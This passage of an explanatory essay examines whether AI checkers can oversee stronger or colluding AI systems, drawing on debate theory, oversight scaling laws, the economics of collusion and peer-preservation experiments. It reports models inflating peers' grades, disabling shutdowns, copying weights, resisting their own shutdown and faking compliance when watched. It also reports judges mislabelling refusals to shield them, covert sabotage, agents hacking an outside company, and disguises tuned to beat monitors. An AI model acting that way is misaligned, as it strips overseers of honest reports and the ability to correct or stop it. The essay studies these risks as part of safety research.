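Reassuring reports from several checkers look the same whether the checkers missed a fault or saw it and kept quiet, but the two problems need different remedies. Checkers that learned the same error in training will make it even if they never communicate. New training data might correct that error without stopping a checker from deliberately protecting its peers.

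Designers could distinguish a blind spot from deliberate concealment by asking the checker about the same fault in a different way. Suppose a checker approves a plan in which one key controls sixty substations. The designers then present the same wiring as an anonymous engineering exercise and ask who could open every breaker. If the checker can't answer, it probably has a blind spot. If it answers at once, it had the knowledge but didn't use it in the audit. It could have been hiding the fault, or the audit's instructions could have directed its attention elsewhere, so designers would have to repeat the test with clearer instructions and a reward for reporting. A checker that recognised the exercise as a test could also pretend not to know the answer.

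### What would settle the matter

The decisive experiment would test checkers on faults planted in realistic work instead of on exam questions. Researchers would plant many kinds of misconduct, such as diverted payments, weakened security and misleading research results. Checkers built on different base models would each review the work alone, and panels of human experts would review the same cases. The researchers would report the number of false alarms and how often all the checkers missed the same fault, which can't be determined from the average correlation between their errors.

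Researchers would then let an attacking system practise against eight of the checkers and try its best disguises on a ninth that it had not practised against. The ninth would be adding real protection if these disguises deceived it no more often than ordinary ones did, but little if nearly all of them worked, even though it had a different name and maker. Repeating this with each checker as the ninth, and with checkers trained to find what the others miss, would show whether designers can create the independence that peer checking needs.

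A few hundred cases would be enough to detect a large shared blind spot. If researchers planted 300 faults and at least one checker caught each of them, they could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 percent of faults of that kind would get past every checker. To show that the rate was below 1 in 100,000, near the figure for nine independent checkers, they would need about 300,000 cases without a joint failure.

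## Whether a checker can catch a stronger system

Even checkers with no shared blind spots may all be too weak. Suppose the trading system has improved itself until it writes far better software than any of the other nineteen. It sells the bank a payments program that is written to steal. The bank's system reads every line and finds nothing wrong, because the theft depends on how two distant parts interact. The bank could use a stronger checker, such as a copy of the trading system's model, but then it would need a reason to believe that checker's report.

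People can trust a weak checker partly because they can test it thoroughly and partly because it couldn't carry out a plot even if it had one. But a weak checker may miss what a stronger system does. Both reasons for trust weaken as the checker gets stronger, so one strong enough to see what the system does may not be trustworthy.

*Scalable oversight* means methods for judging the work of systems more capable than the judge. These methods mostly rely on work being easier to judge than to do. It takes some trial and error to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can check that 83 and 97 do. Likewise, people who can't play the piano can still hear wrong notes.

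Judging work is sometimes harder than producing it, because someone hiding a flaw needs only one good hiding place and the checker has to search all of them. In a few minutes, a programmer can make a login page accept one secret twenty-character password, and a tester who only types in passwords will almost certainly never find it. A checker that reads the code has a much better chance, unless the programmer has disguised the line that accepts the password.

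### A proof that a simple program could check

The clearest success for weak checkers came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, so a program can check it. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof the next day.

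Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that one program accepted the whole proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and another took about 28 minutes on 80. Neither program could have found the proof in any realistic amount of time.

No one had to understand the proof before it was checked. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reported a separate check that found no errors. Two days after the release, Rubinstein's own readable guide was a 265-page draft that still relied on thirteen hypotheses it didn't prove.

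The checker's job is easy because the proof has to contain every step. Each step is tiny, so a longer proof takes more time to check but no more intelligence. If a step is missing, the checker rejects the proof, however persuasive the writing is.

People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it does. The mathematics blog Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's last theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case, since experts had already vetted its statement in Lean's standard library. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups, another recently checked theorem, relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blog's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. Of 290 OpenAI results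 that came with Lean code, the code for about 38 didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did.

The checking program can also have flaws. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), by Lean's creator, reports that AI agents are very effective at finding them. A strong system trying to pass off a false proof might therefore attack the checker. Lean's developers responded by adding several checkers, including some written independently. For the Riemann proof, they also ran the checks on an inert copy, so any malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere.

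Claude wrote one of these checkers under close human supervision. It also wrote a proof that the checker's rules can't lead to a contradiction, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent, and Lean's official checker verified that proof. So people used a strong AI to build a better checker without having to trust its claim that the checker worked. This avoids the dilemma, but it requires an exact definition of what it means for the checker to work.

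### Plans and motives

Suppose the trading system now proposes that its owner buy a shipping company. A weaker checker can confirm the ships' prices, add up the costs and make sure the contracts exist. But whether the purchase is a good idea depends on what customers and competitors will do, and no agreed rules exist for deriving that from today's facts. The plan might also omit a lawsuit or a hidden beneficiary, which may make it look better than an honest plan, whereas a proof with a gap fails the check.

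A stronger system can also look for the plan whose faults the checker is least likely to notice, much as the trading system could test disguises on its own copies of the nine checkers.

Motives are even harder to check, because an honest system and a deceptive one may give the same answer to every question, and a checker can't infer either system's aim from those answers. Researchers can look for evidence in a system's internal workings or in how it behaves when it doesn't know it is being tested, but a stronger system may be better at recognising tests.

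### Debate between AIs

Debate is an attempt to use a strong checker without having to trust it. Two equally able AIs argue for different answers, and a weaker judge picks the winner. Each debater gains only by winning, so it has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The judge only has to recognise a flaw when a debater points it out, which should be easier than finding it alone.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gave this idea a mathematical basis. A judge with limited time can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to check, by reading one adviser's written proof. If two debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, which includes every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

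For example, suppose two AIs disagree about the total of a trillion payments, and the judge has time to do only one addition. The judge asks both for the running total at the halfway point. If their answers differ, the dispute is in the first half. Otherwise, it is in the second. After about 40 rounds of halving, they disagree about a single addition, which the judge can do. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves more generally that the amount a judge must read can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the problem's size.

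The 2018 experiment was much simpler than the theory. Two programs took turns revealing pixels from a picture of a handwritten digit, and a judge that saw six pixels had to identify the digit. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59 to 89 percent. Irving and his colleagues had not yet tested debates in ordinary language.

Later theoretical work has tried to reduce the computation an honest debater needs. In the payments example, the honest debater has to know the correct running totals, which means doing the whole sum beforehand. The 2018 result allowed honest debaters an exponential number of steps, which quickly becomes impossible as problems grow. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debates that an honest AI can win with a polynomial number of steps, which grows far more slowly, even if its opponent uses exponentially many.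 In that setting, an honest checker can beat an opponent with far more computing power.

A dishonest debater can still make an argument too complicated to refute. Suppose it presents a thousand steps that each look 99.9 percent certain, and one is wrong. The honest debater can tell that the conclusion is false but can't find the bad step. If it challenges a random step, the judge will probably see nothing wrong with that step and side with the dishonest debater.

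*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) changes the rules of debate so that the honest side doesn't have to find the flawed step in an argument. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability. The prover must then pick one and argue that its probability is too high or too low. To defend a conclusion that the estimates make unlikely, it has to show that an estimate is wrong. Under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as its opponent.

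The main assumption is stability, meaning that small errors in the estimates must not change the answer much. The thousand-step argument is not stable. If the steps are independent and each has a 99.9 percent chance of being right, the conclusion has only a 37 percent chance, but raising each estimate by a tenth of a percentage point makes the conclusion certain. The guarantee therefore applies only to questions that have stable arguments, and nobody knows how many of the questions people care about have one.

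An AI may not be honest even if it can win debates honestly. According to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), developers would also have to establish that training makes the system good at debate, that it stays honest after training ends, and that occasional errors in its job wouldn't be disastrous. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that even honest debaters can do harm by disclosing dangerous information in their arguments.

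Experiments with people have given debate some support. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), debaters argued over hard questions about a passage that the judges couldn't read. Judges chose the right answer 84 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 74 percent after hearing from a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time. The debaters were people, though, so the gap in ability between them and the judges was small.

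The judge's own biases may be a bigger problem. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) used a language model to write speeches from two plans, one fixing the evidence and conclusion and the other setting the style. This lets researchers change how a debater reasons aloud without changing the facts. The paper concludes that cognitive biases compromise debate as a safety method. If debaters are equally skilled, their persuasiveness may cancel out, but a judge's bias toward one answer remains whoever argues for it.

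### Rating overseers like chess players

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how quickly oversight fails as the gap in ability grows. They had language models play games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent from deceiving it or escaping. They then gave each model two Elo ratings per game, one for each role. Elo ratings come from chess, and the gap between two ratings gives the expected chance of winning:

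overseer's chance = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(opponent's rating − overseer's rating)/400</sup>)

An overseer 400 Elo points behind the system it checks has about a 9 percent chance of catching it. The chance is about 24 percent at 200 points behind and 50 percent against an equal.

Engels and colleagues also took each model's general rating from a website where people compare chatbots' answers. They fitted a line relating this rating to skill in each role, and used it to estimate how often an overseer would succeed against a system whose general rating was 400 points higher.

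| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify the one secret killer among them | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the correct side after three rounds | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor spots a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor keeps an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Three of the results are close to 1/11, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. A model that is 400 points behind in general ability can be much less than 400 points behind in a particular game, or even ahead.

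The debate result looks far better mainly because there are only two answers, so a judge who guesses is right half the time, whereas a random player almost never wins the other games. The judge was right 51.7 percent of the time, which is barely better than chance. Under the Elo formula, a judge rated only 12 points above the debaters in this game would be expected to do as well. Stronger models had higher ratings as judges in the debate game, but not as debaters. This is encouraging because it means a better judge helps and a more persuasive pair of debaters doesn't do much harm.

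In Mafia, greater ability helped villagers detect lies more than it helped the killer tell them, but in Backdoor Code it helped attackers more. Stronger attackers gained because more of their backdoors worked, and those working backdoors were no harder to spot than weaker attackers' were, so this result isn't evidence that cleverer models hide things better.

The estimates assume the number of intermediate overseers that gives the highest chance of success. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an equally able opponent, and each side's rating in the game rises point for point with its general ability rating. Against a system rated 400 points higher in general ability, the overseer has a 50 percent chance of success. If it instead oversees a system rated 200 points above it, and that system oversees the strongest one, each step has a 76 percent chance of success and both succeed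 58 percent of the time. In a game that gives the overseer no advantage, direct oversight succeeds 9 percent of the time, and oversight through the intermediate system succeeds 6 percent of the time.

This arrangement also depends on the middle system being trustworthy if it passes the first check. If it passed by hiding its aims, an untrustworthy system would be overseeing the strongest one. People would also have to repeat the process for each new generation of AI.

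These figures shouldn't be taken as forecasts. Engels and colleagues told their models to deceive or escape, the backdoors were often obvious to people, and another language model decided what happened in Wargames. The models were also much weaker than those of late 2026. The more useful finding is that task design can matter as much as the gap in ability, so developers should look for tasks that favour the overseer.

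### When the judge can't recognise better work

Unlike debate and the other games, much real work has no right answer. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports how six recent models did on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. The models also preferred their own output to better human work.

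If a judge can't see why another system's work is better than its own, it can't reliably grade a system that surpasses it. It might reject a sound plan because it would have written a different one, and approve a poor plan that looks familiar. A company that trained a stronger system on these grades would teach it to produce work the judge approves of, whether or not the work is good.

An example from a month earlier appears in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but gave them too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then treated these failures as an important discovery about the models. A judge with the same understanding of experiments would probably have accepted that conclusion.

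More capable judges don't necessarily do better. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that greater ability didn't reduce their preference for their own work, and could increase it. Familiar wording may be part of the reason, as with judges that favour similar models. Epoch AI's tasks come from a single organisation, so some of the disagreement could also be about taste. But the failed runs were a plain mistake, made by one of the best models available.

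### Which tasks a weaker checker can handle

A weaker checker is enough when people can define success exactly and the stronger system must supply evidence that a simple procedure can test. Mathematical proofs are the best case, and some software comes close. The bank could require the payments program to come with a proof that it never moves money without two valid approvals. A small program could check that proof no matter how clever its author was. But the proof wouldn't stop the trading system from tricking both people who give the approvals.

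They can also handle work that people can test easily before anything depends on it, as the grid engineers did when they tried a false update on two controllers. Complete records help too. If the exchange and the bank both record every payment, a simple accounting program can find a missing million that the trading system has hidden from its owner. It can't if the trading system controls one set of records or never puts the money through the exchange or the bank.

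Ordinary software is somewhere in between. Tests catch faults that appear in normal use, and a weak auditor may catch crude backdoors, but neither can rule out a backdoor that a much stronger programmer has carefully hidden. Debate might let a weak judge settle more questions, if one debater finds the flaw and is willing to report it.

A weaker checker isn't enough for business strategy, political advice or research whose results take years to arrive, because a stronger system can choose what to leave out and the harm may come too late to correct. The checker also can't establish that the stronger system's motives are good. Owners could refuse any work their checkers can't verify, but they would then lose many good plans along with the bad ones.

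Even the easiest kind of checking requires the stronger system to hand over its work. Alpöge published the whole proof to convince people. A company can require its own AIs to show all their work, but the trading system has no reason to send the other nineteen owners a proof of what its rented servers are for.

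## Whether AI systems would act against one another

Finding the trading system's hidden servers only helps if the checker reports them. The trading system would be willing to offer the checker something in return for its silence, and the checker may have its own reasons not to report them.

### The price of silence

Economists have studied the same problem in firms. Tirole (1985) argued in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* that coalitions inside an organisation can greatly weaken supervision. In his model, a supervisor may learn something about a worker that the owner can't see, and the two can gain by hiding it. The owner can prevent this by paying the supervisor more for a report than the worker can pay for silence.

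Suppose a system gains 100 from hidden misconduct, and half of any bribe it pays is lost in disguising the payment. If there is one checker, the system can spend up to 100 on the bribe and the checker receives at most 50, so the owner must offer more than 50 for a confirmed report. If there are five independent checkers and any of them can report, the system has to bribe all five. It can spend only 20 on each, and each receives 10, so a reward of just over 10 is enough.

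| Gain from misconduct | Share of a bribe that arrives | Checkers | Reward must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 1 | 50 |
| 100 | 50% | 5 | 10 |
| 100 | 100% | 5 | 20 |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 5 | 100,000 |

The owner saves money only by rewarding just the first checker that reports. Paying all five just over 10 each would cost as much as using a single checker. The saving also disappears if the five are copies that know they will all make the same choice. Each then compares a bribe of up to 10 with a fifth of one reward, so the reward must again exceed 50.

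The less value a secret deal loses, the larger the reward a checker needs to stay honest. AI systems might bribe one another with computing time or passwords and lose almost nothing in the transfer. They might also offer something that every checker can enjoy at once, such as a change in how the owner trains its next models. The system doesn't have to divide that bribe among the checkers, so adding checkers no longer lowers the reward each one needs. *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) derives the transaction costs of secret deals from the parties' attitudes to risk and finds that they depend on the stakes, so the loss may not stay at half as the stakes grow.

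If the prize is lasting control, the owner may be unable to match the offer, since the prize includes everything the owner has. For example, an owner worth 50,000 can't pay the 100,000 in the last row. Using fifty independent checkers would reduce the required payment to 10,000, but using fifty copies of one model might not. But the system doesn't have control yet, so it can offer only a promise, which works only if the checkers believe it.

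A system can also bribe a checker not to look. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, added such bribes to Tirole's model. They found that the owner can ignore them if supervision is likely to produce information with little effort. Otherwise they matter and are hard to detect, because a checker that never searched hasn't written a false report for anyone to find. The owner could plant faults to test whether the checker finds them.

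Large rewards create another problem, because a checker and a system could stage misconduct and share the money. If the reward is 60 and the offender's fine is 20, the checker can give the offender 40, and each gains 20 after the fine. The fine has to be at least 60, the size of the reward, to make this unprofitable.

These calculations assume that a checker wants what its owner offers, as Brin's bounty-hunting AIs would. They also assume that it has no reason to stay silent unless someone rewards it for doing so. Experiments on current models cast doubt on this second assumption.

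### Models that protect other models

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) gave eight models simulated office jobs at a fictional company. The models came from Anthropic (Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5), Google (Gemini 3 Flash and Pro), OpenAI (GPT 5.2) and Chinese developers (DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7). If the model did its job faithfully, the company would shut down or delete another AI agent. In some of the six scenarios, the model's job was to grade the other agent's work or financial results, and a failing grade meant shutdown. In others, its job was to clear a server that held the other agent's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

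Nobody asked the models to protect the other agent, and they gained nothing by doing so. They only read a record of their past interactions with it, such as 47 rounds of games that test trust. The record included a trust score for the other agent of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.

All eight models sometimes protected the other agent. They inflated its grades, disabled the shutdown process, complied only when they thought people were watching, or copied its weights elsewhere. They did this most for agents with high trust scores, but also for some with low scores.

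The rates varied widely between models. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a trusted agent in 99.7 percent of trials, and that Gemini 3 Pro copied such an agent's weights in up to 97 percent. *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (Dietrich, 2026) summarises GPT 5.2's record as moderate rates of misreporting and tampering, with no copying of weights. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly refused the job openly, called the shutdown unethical and argued that the other agent deserved an appeal. An open refusal leaves the job undone, but the owner knows about it and can give the job to someone else.

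Models also protected themselves more when another agent was present. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31 percent of trials with a peer present and 1 percent without one. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* reports the same effect in a separate experiment, where GPT-4o's resistance to its own shutdown rose from 1 to 43 percent and Gemini 3 Flash's from 2 to 83 percent. But Yang also found cases of full compliance among the four models tested, so the behaviour isn't universal.

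Potter and colleagues measured how much more often each model inflated grades under a shutdown policy than without one. If a model inflated 40 percent of grades under the policy and 10 percent without it, they counted 30 percent as protection. This subtraction excludes inflation caused by ordinary generosity or arithmetic mistakes. For disabling shutdowns and copying weights, they only counted how often each happened, so a model that tries to save any large file from deletion would also have looked protective. Their follow-up, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, added a control that replaced the weights with a customer database.

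*Peer preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication with five of the models, confirmed that protection rises with trust in most scenarios, but the rates replicated less consistently. GPT 5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 10 percentage points of the original rates, while Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. More reasoning made Gemini more protective and made GPT 5.2 and Kimi K2.5 less so. In the Qwen3.5 family, smaller models tended to be more protective than larger ones, which is some evidence that the behaviour doesn't simply increase with ability.

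The replication also replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low grade. The four models tested protected the person about as much as the AI. This counts against a special loyalty among AIs and fits better with one explanation from Potter's group, quoted in Rogelberg's *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (2026), that models are generally averse to harming other agents. A checker with this aversion may still be as useless as a disloyal one to an owner who needs an honest report.

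### How much the setting matters

A model told that it has a trusted partner, and then given a task that will destroy that partner, may respond as if it were a character in a story about loyalty. Models are trained on many such stories. Kahn lists role-play among the explanations the researchers themselves consider possible, along with imitation of patterns in training data and safety training that taught models too broad an idea of harm.

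Google DeepMind had raised a similar doubt in March 2026 about earlier experiments in which models used blackmail to avoid shutdown. According to Kahn, DeepMind found that the blackmail came largely from prompts that stressed the importance of the model achieving its goal. The risk fell to almost nothing without such language, which companies hardly ever use in their real prompts. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, replied that her team's prompts contained no such language.

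That answers DeepMind's specific point, but the prompts weren't neutral either. They included instructions to make a coherent plan, keep working and not expect clarification. The follow-up therefore included runs without these instructions, runs with real company names, and runs where the agents' shared history was only small talk about topics such as weather and travel.

Small changes in wording can greatly change how often a model misbehaves. In one scenario from *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, Gemini summarised a budget that recommended replacing it. Removing a sentence about wiping its weights cut the sabotage rate from 6.2 to 0.2 percent. Across all the paper's ordinary scenarios, Gemini models misbehaved about 2 to 3 percent of the time. *SchemeArena* (2026) found that adding a long-term goal greatly increased scheming in all five agents it tested, though some scheming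 remained when every such prompt was removed.

The behaviour can still cause harm even though it depends on the prompt's wording. Owners of real systems will sometimes write prompts that happen to trigger it, and a real audit often does put the audited system at risk of retraining or replacement. But the dependence on wording weakens the case that models have a stable aim of protecting one another, because such an aim should persist when one sentence is removed from the prompt.

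The behaviour persisted when the test moved from a custom environment to ordinary programming tools, where Gemini 3.1 Pro often copied the other agent's weights. In both transcripts printed in the follow-up, it then told the user what it had done, which a conspirator would have concealed. The setting was still artificial, and in 16 runs the agents inspected the weights and noticed that the file was almost entirely zeros.

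### Judges with a stake in the verdict

A better test of motive keeps the evidence the same and changes the consequences of the verdict. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, asked AI judges whether a Claude model had followed its operator's instructions. In all 18 transcripts, the model had refused work that it thought would distress AI systems or support mass surveillance, so the correct label was always "non-compliant".

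In one version, the judges read that developers would use this label to train future models out of such refusals. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6 percent of the time. When the consequences were reversed, so that the wrong label would discourage refusals, its error rate fell to 16.7 percent. Claude Opus 4.8's fell from 74.4 to 3.3 percent. The transcripts were identical, so carelessness can't explain the difference. Some judges also wrote in their reasoning that they wanted to preserve the refusals.

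These judges seem to have been protecting a kind of behaviour they approved of, rather than a particular AI. In terms of Tirole's model, the outcome itself served as the payment, so nobody had to offer them one, and every judge with the same values would get its full benefit.

Using judges from several companies may help with this. GPT-5.5 mislabelled 11.1 percent of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro 1.1 percent. If judges erred independently, these two and Mythos Preview would all give the wrong label about 0.1 percent of the time. Three Claude judges (Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.7, which mislabelled 83.3 percent) would all give the wrong label at least half the time. However, Lynch and colleagues chose transcripts about matters that Claude models often care about. Other companies' models might mislabel cases that involve their own values.

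Clearer instructions with a strict definition of compliance also reduced Mythos Preview's wrong labels to 6.7 percent, although it returned no valid label in three-quarters of cases, mostly because it refused to choose. When the judges used the original definition but could formally decline to choose, Claude models' wrong labels still ranged from 4.4 to 26.7 percent.

Dietrich proposes hiding the names of the models from the AI that supervises them. This could reduce favouritism towards a known partner, but these judges were reacting to the consequences of their verdicts. Owners could hide those too, as Drexler's condition on shared knowledge suggests, but doing so helped only partly here. With no stated consequence, Mythos Preview still mislabelled 27.8 percent, often by reading a refusal as obedience to some higher instruction.

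### Cooperation without loyalty

AI systems can also work together against people's interests without caring about one another. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano and colleagues had simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to collude. They learned to charge more than the competitive price and to punish a rival's price cut with a temporary price war.

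Those programs needed a very long period of trial and error to reach high prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, first posted in 2024, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found that agents built on language models reached them much faster. The researchers told the agents to seek long-run profit and didn't mention collusion. Seemingly harmless changes in the wording of the instructions affected how high the prices went, and the agents wrote in their plans that they wanted to avoid price wars. Later experiments have reproduced the high prices.

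Sellers in the pricing experiments are unusually well placed to collude because they meet in every round, see each other's prices and all profit if none of them undercuts the others. A critic that reviews one plan and reports only to people has none of these advantages. The experiments are therefore better evidence about rival AIs in an open economy than about well-separated checkers in one company. In an open economy, a bank's system and a trading system may deal with each other every day.

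In 2026, OpenAI's agents built an unsanctioned message board outside the company's planned experiments. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed in July came from a set that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Agents that were stuck had a lot to gain from one another's discoveries. They divided up the work and traded expertise, and some stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access and passwords for the group.

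Hammond and colleagues describe a risk they call "emergent agency", where a group of agents acquires goals or abilities that its members don't have individually. The group was not united, though, as agents got in each other's way and some ignored requests to pause.

One agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised, and it stopped. Another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. Peer checking depends on other agents supporting a decision to stop or raising the alarm.

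OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication began as a side effect of training agents to work in teams. If so, developers might be able to train agents to cooperate only through approved channels. But the incident didn't depend on loyalty, bribes or a long-term plan, so preventing those things wouldn't have stopped it.

### Checkers that did report

AI systems also report one another, often because they are assigned to. Researchers who test models for misconduct commonly have an AI judge read the transcripts and classify what happened. In another of Lynch and colleagues' scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment on another model and secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, and a GPT-5.5 judge classified those runs as covert sabotage. Some models also report people without being asked. In a simulated fraud, GPT-5.5 sometimes helped a company's founder hide a payment,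 but in one run it disobeyed him and warned his lawyer and investors.

Developers already use this willingness to report. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI wrote in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025) that GPT-4o could catch a stronger model cheating on programming tasks by reading its written reasoning. After the message-board incident, OpenAI searched its training records with similar monitors and found that serious unauthorised communication had increased during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. But the company had improved the monitors with hindsight, so they would have caught less at the time.

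The warnings during the incident were less useful. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board, but the people who handled the security response in July didn't know what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that staff traced it to agents using the board but decided the test could continue. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026), OpenAI apparently hadn't known until then that its agents had hacked an outside company. Three days later, another alert led to the investigation that connected the two.

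OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the safeguards on the company's public products would have detected the incident. OpenAI had been running these tests with fewer safeguards. CyberScoop adds that OpenAI later ran its automated reviewer on some of the agents' work and found that the reviewer would have raised flags. Staff are now to receive alerts within 30 minutes, and the work will pause automatically if problems are unresolved.

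The failures that OpenAI describes came mainly from missing coverage and from people not acting on warnings, rather than from a monitor keeping quiet to protect its peers. This is encouraging for a company's own monitors. But such a monitor has a narrow job and usually no history with the agents it reads about. The peer-preservation experiments added a history and told the monitor that an honest report would end the other agent. Developers can leave both details out of a monitor's instructions more easily than they can remove them from an economy where agents work together for months.

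Even a monitor willing to report another system may find nothing to report in that system's written reasoning. *SchemeArena* found cases where agents schemed in their actions without any sign of it in their reasoning.

### Telling protectiveness from alliance

An alliance in Yudkowsky's sense requires each ally to expect to gain from the arrangement and to keep helping when the other isn't in danger. The peer-preservation experiments test neither condition, so reluctance to shut another agent down doesn't show that the two are allied. A clever ally would probably also behave differently from Gemini 3 Pro. It might give an unimportant peer an honest failing grade to earn people's trust, and save its help for a plot that mattered.

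Researchers could separate the explanations by varying one basic scenario. A checker finds that another agent has been moving company money into a hidden account, and has to write a report. The researchers would change one feature at a time and record how often the checker covers up the theft.

| Change to the scenario | If it is reluctant to cause harm | If it is acting out a story | If it is a strategic ally |
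|---|---|---|---|
| The thief is a person | Still covers up | Depends on the story | Mostly reports |
| A report leads to a repair, not deletion | Mostly reports | Depends on the story | Still covers up |
| The thief can never return the favour | Still covers up | Still covers up | Mostly reports |
| The prompt reads like routine office work | Still covers up | Mostly reports | Still covers up |
| The owner's reward beats the thief's best offer | Changes little | Changes little | Mostly reports |

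The replication ran a test similar to the one in the first row, and the result favours reluctance to cause harm as the explanation. The follow-up to the original study went further and made models choose between saving a trusted agent's weights and saving a trusted person's files. In some runs, the models avoided the choice by moving company files to make room for both.

The third row could mislead if the two agents are copies, since copies might help each other without expecting anything in return. Researchers would have to repeat the test with models from different companies. In the last row, they could raise the reward in steps to find the level at which each model reports, which would give a number to use in Tirole's calculation. They could also promise the checker that the owner will archive the other agent's weights. That promise should make a reluctant checker much more honest, but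 it gives an ally little reason to change, because an archived partner can't help with anything.

A capable ally might recognise the scenario as a test and report the theft for that reason. Researchers would have to hide such cases among a checker's ordinary work and compare its conduct with and without signs of monitoring. About a hundred runs of each version would usually distinguish a cover-up rate of 50 percent from one of 30 percent. Researchers would also have to repeat the series as companies update their models. When Potter's group reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up, the results no longer matched its published ones.
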